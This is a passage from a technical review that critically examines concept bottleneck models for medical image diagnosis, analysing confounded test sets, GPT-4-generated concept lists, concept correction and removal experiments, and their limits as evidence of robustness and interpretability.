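| LISA, a method for reducing confounding | 23.0 | 2.3 | 14.2 | 51.3 |
| Linear layer on BioViL image features | 71.6 | 9.4 | 13.7 | 51.1 |
| Post-hoc concept model | 77.4 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 51.1 |
| Label-free concept model | 78.9 | 32.9 | 35.8 | 47.4 |
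| Yan and colleagues' model | 79.6 | 50.7 | 53.4 | 62.4 |

On NIH-age, the classifier using raw image features was only 9.4% accurate, which means it had learned to tell young patients from old almost perfectly and little else. The concept model's accuracy was 41 points higher. On NIH-gender, the concept layer added only 8 points because BioViL's image features were already far more robust than a network trained end to end.

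### How to read a score of 50%

Yan and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,000 NIH-age test images are abnormal. If about half are, guessing would score about 50%, and the model's 50.7% is well within sampling error of that. The model's predictions had almost completely stopped following age, but this result gives no clear sign that it had learned to recognize disease.

A reversed test set can't settle the matter by itself. Consider a set with equal numbers of young normal, young abnormal, old normal and old abnormal patients, so that age carries no information about the diagnosis. Accuracy on it would be

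(accuracy with the training association + accuracy with the association reversed) / 2.

A model that reads only age scores 100% on the matched set and 0% on the reversed set, for an average of 50%. Random guessing also averages 50%, with 50% on each set. A model that scores 90% on the matched set and 50% on the reversed set averages 70%, so it must be using some information about the disease, even though it does no better than guessing on the reversed set. *MIMM-X* (2025), which tests a different method on chest X-rays confounded by sex and age, evaluates each model on matched, reversed and balanced sets. Yan and colleagues plotted accuracy on matched validation images as a training curve but tabulated only the reversed results.

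Covid-mix has to be read differently because its association disappears in testing instead of reversing. The Guangzhou patients were one to five years old. A model that had learned to label small children as having pneumonia and everyone else as having COVID-19 would get the COVID-19 test images right and most of the NIH pneumonias wrong, scoring about 50%. Every baseline scored between 47% and 52%. The concept model did clearly better, with 62.4% on 462 images. Its score may still partly reflect the source of the images, because the COVID-19 X-rays came from the same collections in training and testing.

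### Accuracy on ordinary test sets

When training and test images came from the same distribution, the concept model roughly matched BioViL's image features. It scored 63.3% against 63.7% on NIH-CXR with six diagnoses, and 78.0% against 78.1% on a four-class version of COVID-QU that adds "lung opacity" to the usual three classes. It did slightly better than BioViL's features on a set of children's pneumonia X-rays (88.5% against 86.7%) and on Open-i, a collection from Indiana University (72.8% against 71.0%). The other two concept models scored within about two points of it, except on COVID-QU, where the label-free model scored only 72.2%.

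BioViL is a weak baseline on COVID-QU, so this result may understate how much accuracy the bottleneck loses. Yan and colleagues repeated their experiments with CLIP, which was trained on general images, and with MedCLIP, a medical version.

| Encoder (accuracy, %) | NIH-age: image features | NIH-age: concepts | COVID-QU: image features | COVID-QU: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioViL | 9.4 | 50.7 | 78.1 | 78.0 |
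| MedCLIP | 5.5 | 20.1 | 89.0 | 64.8 |
| CLIP | 4.0 | 15.0 | 93.0 | 71.9 |

CLIP's image features beat the BioViL concept model by 15 points on COVID-QU, so a hospital choosing a classifier by its benchmark score would not have chosen the concept model. However, CLIP may partly be recognizing which source an image came from, which these scores can't be used to distinguish from real diagnostic skill.

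The NIH-age results also limit the robustness claim. Concepts helped with every encoder, but with CLIP and MedCLIP, predictions still followed age most of the time, so the improvement to 50.7% depended heavily on BioViL. On Covid-mix, however, concepts scored by CLIP reached 64.9%, slightly more than with BioViL. CLIP is a general-purpose model and unlikely to be good at spotting crazy paving, which makes it harder to credit the Covid-mix gain to medical findings.

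### Changing the pooling and the phrases

When Yan and colleagues replaced average pooling with a small convolutional layer trained on the heatmaps, accuracy rose to 57.5% on NIH-age but fell to 61.2% on NIH-gender and 50.0% on Covid-mix. A trained linear layer over the heatmaps did worse than averaging on all four confounded datasets. Averaging has no parameters to fit, so there are fewer ways for the confounder to re-enter the model during training, and it keeps one readable score per concept.

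Yan and colleagues tested random subsets of the concepts, with 8 to 28 concepts for NIH-gender and NIH-CXR and 2 to 12 for pneumonia. Accuracy stayed mostly stable as long as each class kept a few concepts.

The wording of the concepts mattered much more on the confounded data. On NIH-age, accuracy was 50.7% with GPT-4's own list, 44.8% with descriptions written by radiologists, and 38.5% with phrases that GPT-4 extracted from 100 real radiology reports. Adding a negated version of every concept ("no pleural effusion" and so on) lowered accuracy to 41.3%. On NIH-CXR all these lists scored within 0.6 points of one another, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown which list let through more information about the patient's age.

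Yan and colleagues also gave GPT-4 deliberately bad prompts. When they asked it for random visual features in a photo, a model using the resulting phrases still reached 56.0% accuracy on NIH-CXR, compared with 63.3% for the proper concepts. They took the drop as evidence that good prompts matter. The 56.0% matters at least as much, because the phrases had nothing to do with the six diagnoses. As the algebra above shows, any set of phrase vectors lets part of the image features through, and the head can learn to use that part whatever the phrases mean. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model detects the findings on its list.

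### A retest with trained concept classifiers

The closest retest came a year later in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) wrote that the earlier model's robustness came with a severe loss of accuracy on images like those in training. They sought a better compromise between robustness and accuracy with a model called KnoBo.

KnoBo differs from the earlier pipeline at each stage. GPT-4 wrote its 150 concepts as yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there lung collapse?", after reading passages from medical articles in PubMed. For each question, a smaller language model then read 2,000 radiology reports from MIMIC-CXR and marked whether the finding was present. Those answers served as labels for a separate logistic regression that detects the concept in image features. Finally, the training of the linear head included a penalty equal to the average of

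|tanh(w) − d|

over all its weights, where d is +1 if a language model expected the concept to count toward the class and −1 if it expected the opposite. This discourages the head from, say, counting clear lungs as a sign of disease because the training data happen to suggest it.

Yang and colleagues built five X-ray datasets confounded by sex, age, body position, race or hospital, and reported accuracy on test data where the association matched training and where it was reversed. Their age groups were less extreme (30 or under and 60 or over). In the hospital dataset, atelectasis images came from one source (NIH or CheXpert) and effusion images from the other, and the sources were swapped for testing.

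| Model (accuracy, %) | Age, matched | Age, reversed | Hospital, matched | Hospital, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on image features | 95.0 | 11.4 | 99.6 | 6.8 |
| Post-hoc concept model | 95.0 | 10.8 | 99.6 | 8.2 |
| LaBo | 92.8 | 14.4 | 98.4 | 14.9 |
| LSL | 79.8 | 53.8 | 95.0 | 31.8 |
| KnoBo | 88.8 | 38.8 | 91.6 | 52.3 |

Of the models compared, LaBo is the most similar to Yan and colleagues' model. It also takes concepts from GPT-4 and scores them by image-text similarity, though it selects them using the confounded training data. It was hardly more robust than plain image features. LSL (language-shaped learning) has no concept layer. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned its image encoder on the same concept labels that KnoBo uses, then fitted a linear layer to the resulting features.

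KnoBo averaged 63.8% over matched and reversed images in the age test, so it had learned something about disease as well as age, although its 38.8% on reversed images was below the earlier model's 50.7%. LSL averaged 66.8% on age, but KnoBo was well ahead of it on hospitals. Across all five datasets, reversed accuracy was 30.7% for the linear layer, 55.1% for LSL and 58.8% for KnoBo. Most of the protection against confounding therefore seems to come from training the encoder or the concept classifiers on what radiologists wrote in their reports, and less from forcing the diagnosis through a bottleneck. The bottleneck did help on ordinary test sets, where KnoBo averaged 73.1%, compared with 67.0% for LSL and 73.8% for the linear layer.

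The same study suggests that the image-text similarity scores were a bigger problem for the GPT-4 pipeline than the concepts GPT-4 wrote. Yang and colleagues combined confounded and ordinary accuracy into one overall score, which was 73.7 for KnoBo. The score barely changed, to 72.9, when GPT-4 wrote the concepts from a prompt alone, without any articles to read. It fell to 69.9 when image-text similarity replaced the trained concept classifiers.

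*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) examined six vision-language models and found that a classifier could recover patients' age, sex and race from the image vectors. All six models were also worse at recognizing pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, in patients without a chest drain. The drain is a treatment for pneumothorax, so its presence reveals the diagnosis. Similarity scores computed from such vectors can reflect these cues even when they are labeled as medical concepts. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) points out more generally that a concept bottleneck offers no guarantee against confounding if the concepts themselves are confounded.

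### One radiologist and two edited X-rays

Yan and colleagues also had a board-certified radiologist review the model's explanations for ten X-rays from the pneumonia set, all of which the model had classified correctly. The radiologist mostly agreed with the concepts the model had relied on, such as consolidation and air bronchograms, but found pleural effusion hard to judge because the patients had been lying down and the images had low resolution. With one reader and no misclassified images, the review tests only whether the explanations are plausible. It can't show how often a correct diagnosis is based on a wrong concept, or whether the explanations would help a doctor notice an error.

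Yan and colleagues examined four misclassified X-rays and attributed the errors more to the concept scores than to the head, whose weights mostly agreed with medical knowledge. One normal X-ray was classified as pneumonia because of a high score for "presence of alveolar consolidation". Lowering that score by hand from 0.54 to 0.44 changed the diagnosis to normal. In another X-ray, raising the same score from 0.35 to 0.55 and lowering "defined cardiac borders" from 0.63 to 0.53 changed the diagnosis from normal to pneumonia.

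The researchers chose these new values themselves, knowing the right diagnosis, so the two examples show only that a correction can work. Every similarity score in both X-rays lay between 0.35 and 0.73, a range so narrow that a shift of 0.1 was enough to reverse a diagnosis. Setting a concept to 0 or 1, as a later model built on this pipeline encourages, would therefore carry the same risk as the maximal corrections in the ultrasound study.

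## Correcting and removing concepts in a COVID-19 and pneumonia classifier

Alam and colleagues kept the outline of Yan and colleagues' GPT-4 pipeline but changed the encoders, the pooling and the number of concepts. They also tested interventions on a larger scale than Yan and colleagues, who had edited two X-rays by hand. Alam and colleagues plotted accuracy as they corrected or removed increasing numbers of concepts. Both tests gave the results they had hoped for, but much of each result follows from the design of the test.

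### The model

GPT-4 wrote 20 concepts for each of three classes (COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal). CheXagent, a vision-language model tuned for chest X-rays, turns a radiograph into a list of vectors, one for each position in the image. Mistral Embed, a general-purpose text model, turns each concept into a vector of the same length. A concept's score is the highest cosine similarity between its vector and any position's vector, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A linear head computes the diagnosis from these scores. The paper uses N for both the number of concepts per class and the number of inputs to the head. The head probably takes all three lists, which would give it 60 inputs and 180 weights.

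Max pooling suits findings confined to one spot, such as a small patch of consolidation, which averaging over the whole image would dilute. It suits normal findings less well. "Clear lung fields" should apply to all of both lungs, but with max pooling a single clear region is enough for a high score, even if the rest of the lung is white.

The rescaling also affects what a score means. The paper says only that the concept vector is normalized to a scale between 0 and 1. If the program does this separately for each image, the best-matching phrase always gets 1 and the worst always gets 0. Three phrases with raw similarities of 0.031, 0.028 and 0.025 would get scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, although the image matches all three about equally badly. A score of 1 would then mean only that the phrase was the closest match on the list, and the finding it describes might still be absent.

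### Separately trained encoders

Yan and colleagues took both encoders from BioViL, which had learned from X-rays paired with their reports. That training pulls each image's vector toward the vector of its report, so a high similarity between an image and a phrase is some evidence that the phrase describes the image. Alam and colleagues took the image vectors from one model and the text vectors from another, and describe no step that aligns the two.

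A little geometry shows why this matters. Suppose someone rotated every text vector by the same rotation Q. The similarity between any two texts would stay the same, because

(Qtᵢ) · (Qtⱼ) = tᵢ · tⱼ.

The rotated text model would therefore be exactly as good at comparing texts, the task it was trained for, but its similarities to the image vectors, vₚ · (Qtⱼ), would be different. Training on text alone doesn't determine the rotation, so it can't ensure that the vector for "crazy-paving pattern" points toward X-rays that show crazy paving. Some correspondence might exist anyway, but the paper reports no test of the concept scores against known findings.

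The model can still classify well, because the head can learn from the scores regardless of what the phrases mean. If COVID-19 images score low on "crazy-paving pattern", training gives that concept a negative weight for COVID-19. A doctor who reads the concept list then gets a false explanation.

### Where the 81% comes from

Alam and colleagues report an accuracy of 81% on COVID-QU and compare it with that of four other models. The table below shows their figures alongside those Yan and colleagues published a year earlier.

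| Model | Accuracy listed by Alam and colleagues | Accuracy reported by Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47% | 93.0% (linear layer on image features) |
| BioViL image features | 78% | 78.1% |
| Label-free concept model | 72% | 72.2% |
| Yan and colleagues' concept model | 78% | 78.0% |
| Post-hoc concept model | not listed | 79.1% |
| Alam and colleagues' concept model | 81% | – |

Three of the four baselines match the older figures after rounding. Alam and colleagues also cite Yan and colleagues' paper for BioViL in their table, but cite the BioViL researchers in their text. Alam and colleagues almost certainly copied these three numbers instead of rerunning the models.

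The two teams used different versions of COVID-QU. Yan and colleagues used the four-class version, with 21,159 images, while Alam and colleagues used the later three-class version, with 33,920. A three-point gap between different models on different datasets is weak evidence of which model is better. The post-hoc concept model, which Alam and colleagues left out, would have narrowed the gap to two points.

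The source of CLIP's 47% is harder to trace. It may be a zero-shot result, which comes from comparing each image with a description of each class, without any further training. Zero-shot results on these images vary widely. Yang and colleagues got 6.7% from OpenAI's CLIP on the four-class version, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The same encoder reached 91.0% with a trained linear layer on top. The CLIP row is therefore a misleading guide to how well a black-box classifier does on this task.

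The most useful comparison would have been with a linear layer trained directly on CheXagent's image features, using the same training and test images. It would have shown how much accuracy is lost to the bottleneck. Without it, the improvement over older models could come entirely from CheXagent, a newer encoder made for chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues trained linear layers on nine encoders with the four-class data, and accuracy ranged from 82.9% to 95.3%, always above the concept model's 81%. The datasets differ here too, but Alam and colleagues' task was probably easier because it had three classes instead of four. Their bottleneck may well lower accuracy by ten points or more.

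The composition of the dataset also limits what we can conclude from the 81% figure. According to *COVID-19 Infection Localization and Severity Grading from Chest X-ray Images*, 10,814 of the 11,956 COVID-19 radiographs came from a single collection, BIMCV-COVID19+, and the rest from a few smaller ones. The paper lists three other collections as the sources of the pneumonia and normal images. Each supplied both of those classes but no COVID-19 images.

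A model could therefore identify every COVID-19 image by recognizing where it came from. If it then called everything else pneumonia, its accuracy would be

(11,956 + 11,263) / 33,920 = 68%,

without any ability to tell a sick lung from a healthy one. To reach 81%, it would need to classify only 71% of the remaining images correctly, in a choice between two classes. The dataset's makers report sensitivity and specificity above 99% for detecting COVID-19, which fits with the class being easy to pick out, for whatever reason. Alam and colleagues ran no test with a reversed or balanced confounder, so it's unclear how much of their accuracy depends on the source.

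### Correcting concepts on the misclassified images

To test correction, Alam and colleagues took the test images the model had misclassified, ranked the concepts by contribution, and corrected them in order, starting with the largest contributor. They report "a significant increase in performance" after three or four corrections. They plot the increase as a curve but give no numbers for it in the text.

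Because this result comes only from misclassified images, accuracy started at 0% and could not fall. Any intervention that changes some answers will probably make some of them right. For example, a rule that switched every diagnosis to one of the other two classes at random would raise accuracy on these images from 0% to about 50%. On the full test set, the same rule would make every correct diagnosis wrong and lower accuracy from 81% to about 9.5%.

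More generally, if an intervention repairs a share r of the wrong diagnoses and spoils a share b of the right ones, overall accuracy becomes

0.81 (1 − b) + 0.19 r.

The intervention raises accuracy only if b, the share of correct diagnoses it spoils, is less than about 0.23 times r, the share of errors it repairs. If it repairs half of the errors, for example, it lowers accuracy when it also spoils more than 12% of the correct diagnoses. In the bird experiment in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, intervention repaired 61% of the errors and spoiled 10% of the correct predictions. The same rates here would raise accuracy from 81% to about 84.5%. The gain would look much larger on a curve of the repaired images alone.

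Correction is meant for wrong diagnoses, but a doctor has to choose which X-rays to correct without knowing which ones the model got wrong. Testing correction only on misdiagnosed X-rays leaves out that choice. The test also needed a comparison with correcting concepts in random order. Without one, the curve can't show that a concept's contribution is a good guide to whether it needs correcting.

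### What "correcting" could mean without concept labels

A bigger problem is that the paper never defines a correction, and COVID-QU has no recorded concept values to restore. The dataset includes lung outlines for every image, and its makers also used outlines of infected areas for 2,913 COVID-19 images. The infection outlines show where the infection is, but not whether it looks like ground-glass opacity, crazy paving or consolidation.

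Alam and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues for their intervention techniques, but Shin and colleagues took the correct values from stored labels. The front page of Alam and colleagues' code repository mentions interventions that correct misclassified samples but doesn't define them either. Manual correction seems unlikely. An accuracy of 81% on the standard test set of 6,788 images leaves about 1,290 errors. Four corrections for each would have required more than 5,000 judgments from a radiologist, and the paper doesn't mention one.

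The researchers may have used a rule instead, and different rules test different things. In the invented example below, the classifier diagnoses a COVID-19 patient with pneumonia. The table omits the logit for "normal" because it is far lower than the other two.

| Concept | Score | Weight for COVID-19 | Weight for pneumonia | Contribution to COVID-19 | Contribution to pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
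| Lobar consolidation | 0.7 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −0.35 | 1.40 |
| Air bronchograms | 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Peripheral ground-glass opacities | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Crazy-paving pattern | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Clear lung fields | 0.3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| **Logit** | | | | **0.80** | **2.10** |

Lobar consolidation contributes the most to the predicted class, so it comes first.

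- **Deleting the contribution.** Setting the score to 0 raises the COVID-19 logit to 1.15 and lowers the pneumonia logit to 0.70. The diagnosis is now right, though nobody has looked at the X-ray.
- **Inferring the value from the diagnosis.** GPT-4 wrote "lobar consolidation" for the pneumonia class and this patient has COVID-19, so a program could mark the concept absent. The score becomes 0 again and the result is identical, but the correction has used the answer that the model was supposed to find.
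- **Asking a radiologist.** COVID-19 can develop into consolidation at a late stage. If the radiologist sees it in this patient, the right score is 1. The COVID-19 logit falls to 0.65, the pneumonia logit rises to 2.70, and the model is further from the right diagnosis than before.

Only the third of these is the kind of correction that would matter in a hospital, and it is the only one that fails here. The other two work because they weaken whatever most supported the wrong class. Any of the three could produce a rising curve, so the curve isn't evidence that the model had misjudged the findings and would have classified the image correctly with the right values.

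Even a proper correction changes the prediction for only one image. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (2026) points out that corrections at test time don't fix systematic faults, such as a shortcut learned from biased data. If the classifier identifies COVID-19 partly by the collection an image came from, it will still do so for the next patient after a doctor corrects the concepts for this one.

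### Removing concepts in three orders

In the removal test, Alam and colleagues deleted concept contributions across the test set in largest-first, smallest-first, or random order, and measured performance after each step. Performance declined sharply when they removed the largest first. They conclude that this "validates that the models indeed learn to predict from the concept contributions".

That conclusion is true, but it was true before the experiment, because the head has no other input.

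The difference between the orders also follows largely from arithmetic. Take an image that the model classifies correctly, and let dⱼ be the amount that concept j adds to the margin, meaning the logit of the right class minus the logit of its closest rival:

dⱼ = (weight for the right class − weight for the rival) × sⱼ.

The margin is the sum of all the dⱼ, and the diagnosis scores higher than the rival as long as the margin is positive. Suppose six concepts contribute 1.5, 1.0, 0.6, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.8, for a margin of 2.2. The table shows the margin as concepts are removed.

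| Concepts removed | Largest first | Random order, on average | Smallest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 | −1.1 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 5 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the concepts with the largest contributions first changes the diagnosis after two steps. Starting with the smallest strengthens the diagnosis initially, because those concepts counted against it, and the diagnosis doesn't change until no concepts are left. For any set of contributions and any number of removals, removing the largest lowers the margin the most, and removing the smallest leaves it highest.

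This argument holds whatever the concepts are named. A head trained on the scores of 60 irrelevant phrases would produce curves in the same order, so the removal test can't show whether the score for "consolidation" measures consolidation.

The guarantee is exact only when concepts are ranked by their effect on the margin. Alam and colleagues ranked them by contribution, which can put a concept near the top even if it supports COVID-19 and pneumonia equally. They don't say whether they ranked concepts separately for each image, whether they used the predicted class or the true one, or whether "smallest" meant closest to zero or most negative. These choices would change the shape of the curves but would be unlikely to reverse their order, since concepts with large contributions usually have large effects on the margin.

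The curves' endpoints are also not very informative, because the three curves can differ only between them. All three start at 81% accuracy. Once every concept is removed, the head described in the paper gives each class a logit of 0, so the scores no longer distinguish the patients. If the program breaks the tie by always choosing the same class, accuracy is between 32% and 35%, depending on the class.

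The point at which performance starts to fall indicates how many concepts the diagnoses depend on. If it fell after two or three removals, a few concepts would decide most diagnoses, and a doctor could review them quickly. A fall after thirty would mean that the evidence is spread over many small contributions, so a list of the top five would leave out most of the reasoning. Alam and colleagues don't discuss where the fall begins, and it is easy to misjudge from their plot because the number of removed concepts is on a logarithmic axis. With 60 concepts, the first eight removals take up half the width of such an axis, so a steady decline would look flat at first and then steep.

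The two tests may also be less independent than they look. Deleting the largest contributions to the predicted class pushes the model away from its prediction. This lowers accuracy on images the model had classified correctly, as in the removal test, and raises it on images the model had misclassified, as in the correction test. If "correcting" meant deleting concepts, or marking the concepts of the wrong class absent, both curves would come from essentially the same operation on different images.

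### From contributions to a written report

Alam and colleagues built the classifier as the first stage of a system that writes radiology reports. The second stage uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before writing. The predicted class determines which of three disease-specific agents (language models with assigned roles) searches a database of clinical documents from the US National Institutes of Health. A "radiologist" agent then scores each concept's influence based on those documents, and a "medical writer" agent turns the result into a report.

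This design makes the report depend less directly on the classifier's calculations. Anyone can check a contribution by hand, but the influence score depends on the retrieved documents, and the paper gives no formula for it. A wrong diagnosis also carries over into the report, because it activates the agent for the wrong disease, which then retrieves text supporting that diagnosis.

Five language models graded the system's reports on five criteria, including correctness and clinical usefulness. The average grades ranged from 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.86 for reports from GPT-4. The graders compared each report with a reference written by another AI model, Dragonfly-Med, and no radiologist took part. The comparison varied how the system wrote its reports but not which concepts it received, so it can't show whether accurate concept contributions improve a report. Giving the system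 shuffled contributions would have tested that directly.

In 2025, the team turned the system into an interactive demonstration. A user uploads an X-ray and sees an editable list of concepts, sorted by the absolute size of their contributions. Each concept has a heatmap showing where in the image its phrase matched best. Changing a score updates the diagnosis, and the user can then request a report and ask questions about it in a chat window. The heatmaps come from the same similarities between CheXagent and Mistral vectors as the scores, so they have the same weakness. A bright spot labeled "pulmonary consolidation" marks the best match for the phrase's vector, whether or not there is consolidation there. The team has not yet studied how clinicians use the tool.

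## Removing concepts in other image classifiers

The removal curves for COVID-19 and pneumonia came from removing concepts one after another from a model that was otherwise unchanged. Studies of other kinds of images have used at least four removal designs, which can show different things.

| What the researchers remove | Do they retrain the model? | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Every concept scored above a threshold | No | Whether the output depends on the concept scores as a whole |
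| One concept at a time | No | Whether the trained model depends on that concept while the others stay in place |
| One concept after another until performance suffers | Yes, at every step | How many concepts the task needs |
| Concepts that an expert considers misleading | Yes, on reweighted data | Whether the model can learn to do without them |

### Removing everything above a threshold

Placenta accreta spectrum is a dangerous condition in which the placenta grows too deeply into the wall of the womb. In *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade the condition's severity from ultrasound. They used 671 scans, three grades and 45 concepts.

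To see whether the grade depended on the concepts, the researchers set every concept score above a threshold to zero and then lowered the threshold. At 0.8, accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.3%. At 0.1, which left only very low concept scores unchanged, accuracy fell to 56.4% and AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.702. They concluded that the classifier relies strongly on its concepts.

An AUROC of 0.702 is still well above chance, though almost every finding was supposedly gone. The design of the model may explain this. It represents each concept as a vector instead of a single number, using the blend

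p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻,

where p is the concept score, c⁺ is a vector for "present" and c⁻ is a vector for "absent". The network computes both vectors from the image. Setting p to 0 would therefore leave the "absent" vector in place, and that vector can still carry information about the scan.

The test also lacked a control. Removing dozens of concepts will harm most classifiers, whichever concepts they are. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how large this general damage can be, using intensive-care records instead of images. They extracted concepts such as acute kidney injury from the internal state of a network that predicts death in hospital. For each patient, they removed 64 selected concepts in order of importance and, as a control, in ten random orders.

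The gap between removing the most important concepts and removing random ones was widest at 26 concepts. Removing the 26 most important changed the predicted probability of death by 0.170 on average, while removing 26 at random changed it by 0.099, more than half as much. The two curves met at 64, when all the concepts had been removed.

Comparing several concept rankings with one another is a stricter test than comparing one ranking with random order. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) ran this stricter test in *FaCT*, using a network that classifies everyday photographs. They deleted concepts from most to least important according to several measures, since a better measure should make performance fall faster. Ranking by contribution made performance fall faster than the approximate measures from earlier work did.

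### One concept at a time

Ji, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed single concepts from a model for colonoscopy images. The model classifies polyps as conventional, malignant or sessile serrated lesions, the last of which are flat, pale and easy to miss. The model uses 62 concepts based on standard polyp classification systems. For each concept, the researchers set the score to zero in every test image and recalculated F1. F1 was 93.8% before any removal, and removing a concept changed it by between -0.80 and +0.40 points.

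Ji and colleagues ranked the concepts by these changes, with "necrotic or darkened tissue areas" first. The ranking depends on very few images, since a change of 0.8 points is about four of the 508 images. The drops also varied between the five test folds by about as much as their average size.

The researchers concluded from the small effects that the model combines evidence from many concepts, as endoscopists do. The effects would also be small if one concept could substitute for another. The list includes both "spontaneous bleeding from the lesion" and "friable tissue that bleeds on contact", so removing one leaves much of the same evidence in place.

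An invented pneumonia case shows how redundant concepts can mislead. "Consolidation" and "airspace opacity" both score 0.9, and all other concepts together contribute −0.60. The table gives the logit for two label heads that divide the weight differently.

| Weights for consolidation and opacity | Nothing removed | Consolidation removed | Opacity removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.60 |
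| 3.0 and 0 | 2.10 | −0.60 | 2.10 | −0.60 |

With equal weights, removing either concept alone leaves the diagnosis unchanged, but removing both reverses it. With all the weight on consolidation, that concept looks essential and opacity looks useless, even though the patient, the scores and the starting logit are the same. Training can divide the weight between two such concepts almost by chance, so a test that removes single concepts needs to be paired with one that removes related concepts together.

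Image differences unrelated to the polyps themselves may also explain why removing any one concept hardly affected F1. The images of sessile serrated lesions measured 1,280 × 720 pixels, and those of the other two classes measured 1,920 × 1,080. Ji and colleagues resized them all to 512 × 512, but differences in sharpness or equipment may have remained. If many concept scores reflected those differences, the classifier could still use them after any one concept was removed.

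A concept that matters for only some patients may also have little effect on an average over the whole test set. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides cases among several small "experts", each with its own logical rules about concepts. Its model for pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR has three experts. A concept could decide every case that goes to one expert and none that go to the other two.

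Ghosh and colleagues list zeroing relevant concepts among their tests of whether the explanations match the original network. Zeroing is harder to interpret in a model with several experts, because the component that assigns images to experts also uses the concept scores. Zeroing a concept can therefore send an image to a different expert as well as change the evidence used to classify it.

### Zeroing concepts that should not matter

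Removing a concept that has nothing to do with a class should ideally change nothing. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They compared an ordinary sparse linear head with a "Hoeffding" head, which replaces each product of weight and score with a curve:

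z = f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + fₖ(sₖ) (plus a constant).

For instance, a curve can stay low until the score reaches a certain level, then rise steeply and level off. The method also constrains the curves so that, in theory, a concept that adds no information beyond the others gets a curve of zero.

The researchers went through the concepts that each head counted in favor of a class and marked the clearly irrelevant ones. The linear head had 13 irrelevant concepts. Its evidence for "frog" included "horse's foot", "feline" and "ratline", a rope rung in a ship's rigging. Zeroing all 13 lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%. The Hoeffding head had 5 irrelevant concepts, and zeroing them lowered accuracy only from 96.2% to 95.1%.

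The different numbers of concepts removed account for some of this contrast. Per concept, the linear head lost about 0.9 points and the Hoeffding head about 0.2, though this adjustment is rough because the effects of several removals don't add up. A random control would have helped here too, because a linear head might lose several points when any 13 concepts are zeroed.

Another of their tests used MetaShift, a collection of photographs in which an object's surroundings change between training and testing. In training, most beds appeared with cats, and in testing they appeared with dogs. When Bénard and colleagues set the concept "cat" to zero, the linear head's accuracy on beds fell from 78% to 0%, while the Hoeffding head's fell from 87% to 82%. They took this as a sign that the linear head had relied entirely on the cats. But the test photographs showed dogs, and the same head had classified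 78% of those beds correctly before the removal, so the value zero itself probably caused some of the drop.

### What a zero does to the label head

Let w be a concept's weight, s its score in one image, and s̄ its average score over the training images. The contribution is then the sum of a constant part and a varying part:

ws = ws̄ + w(s − s̄).

Setting the score to zero removes both the constant part ws̄ and the varying part w(s − s̄). The constant part is the same for every image, so it acts as a constant term in the head. Only the varying part helps to tell images apart.

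The constant part can be much larger than the varying part. On CIFAR-10, the CLIP similarities that Bénard and colleagues obtained averaged 0.15, and 90% were between 0.11 and 0.19. Zeroing a concept with typical scores would change the logit by about 0.15w, although during training the concept's contribution seldom differed from its average by more than 0.04w. The head would therefore receive a kind of input that was absent from its training.

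For this reason, Ji and colleagues call their polyp experiment a functional probe and not a causal test. Their model learned to imitate similarities of the same kind, so a score of zero is probably unlike most of its training data. Bénard and colleagues reduced the problem by rescaling each concept so that its lowest training score became 0. Zero then occurs in the training data for each concept, but zeroing still deletes the constant part, and setting several concepts to zero may produce a combination that no real image has.

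The bed result fits this account. If "cat" had a large positive weight for "bed", zeroing it would lower the logit for "bed" in every photograph, until the model could no longer predict that class. Accuracy on keyboards also rose from 92% to 98%, as one would expect if the model had stopped predicting "bed".

A similar shift occurred on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In training, most birds appear on the background typical of their kind. After Bénard and colleagues zeroed the background concepts in the Hoeffding model, its accuracy on landbirds over water rose from 58.0% to 97.7%, but its accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 89.3% to 36.1%. The model classified most pictures as landbirds, regardless of which kind of bird they showed. The researchers attribute this to poor calibration after removing concepts without retraining.

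Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a related problem with everyday photographs. In one layer, accuracy dropped sharply after they deleted only a few concepts, which contributed to every decision the network made. When they repeated the test without deleting those concepts, ranking concepts by contribution still performed best. A sharp early drop can therefore mean that the deleted concepts are ones the network always needs, rather than evidence for a particular class.

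Replacing a score with its training average would remove only the part of the score that varies between images. Yeo and colleagues compared similar options for removing raw measurements from patient records: deleting a measurement, replacing it with the median over all patients, and replacing it with the same patient's nearest other value. They preferred the last option because it came closest to a realistic record.

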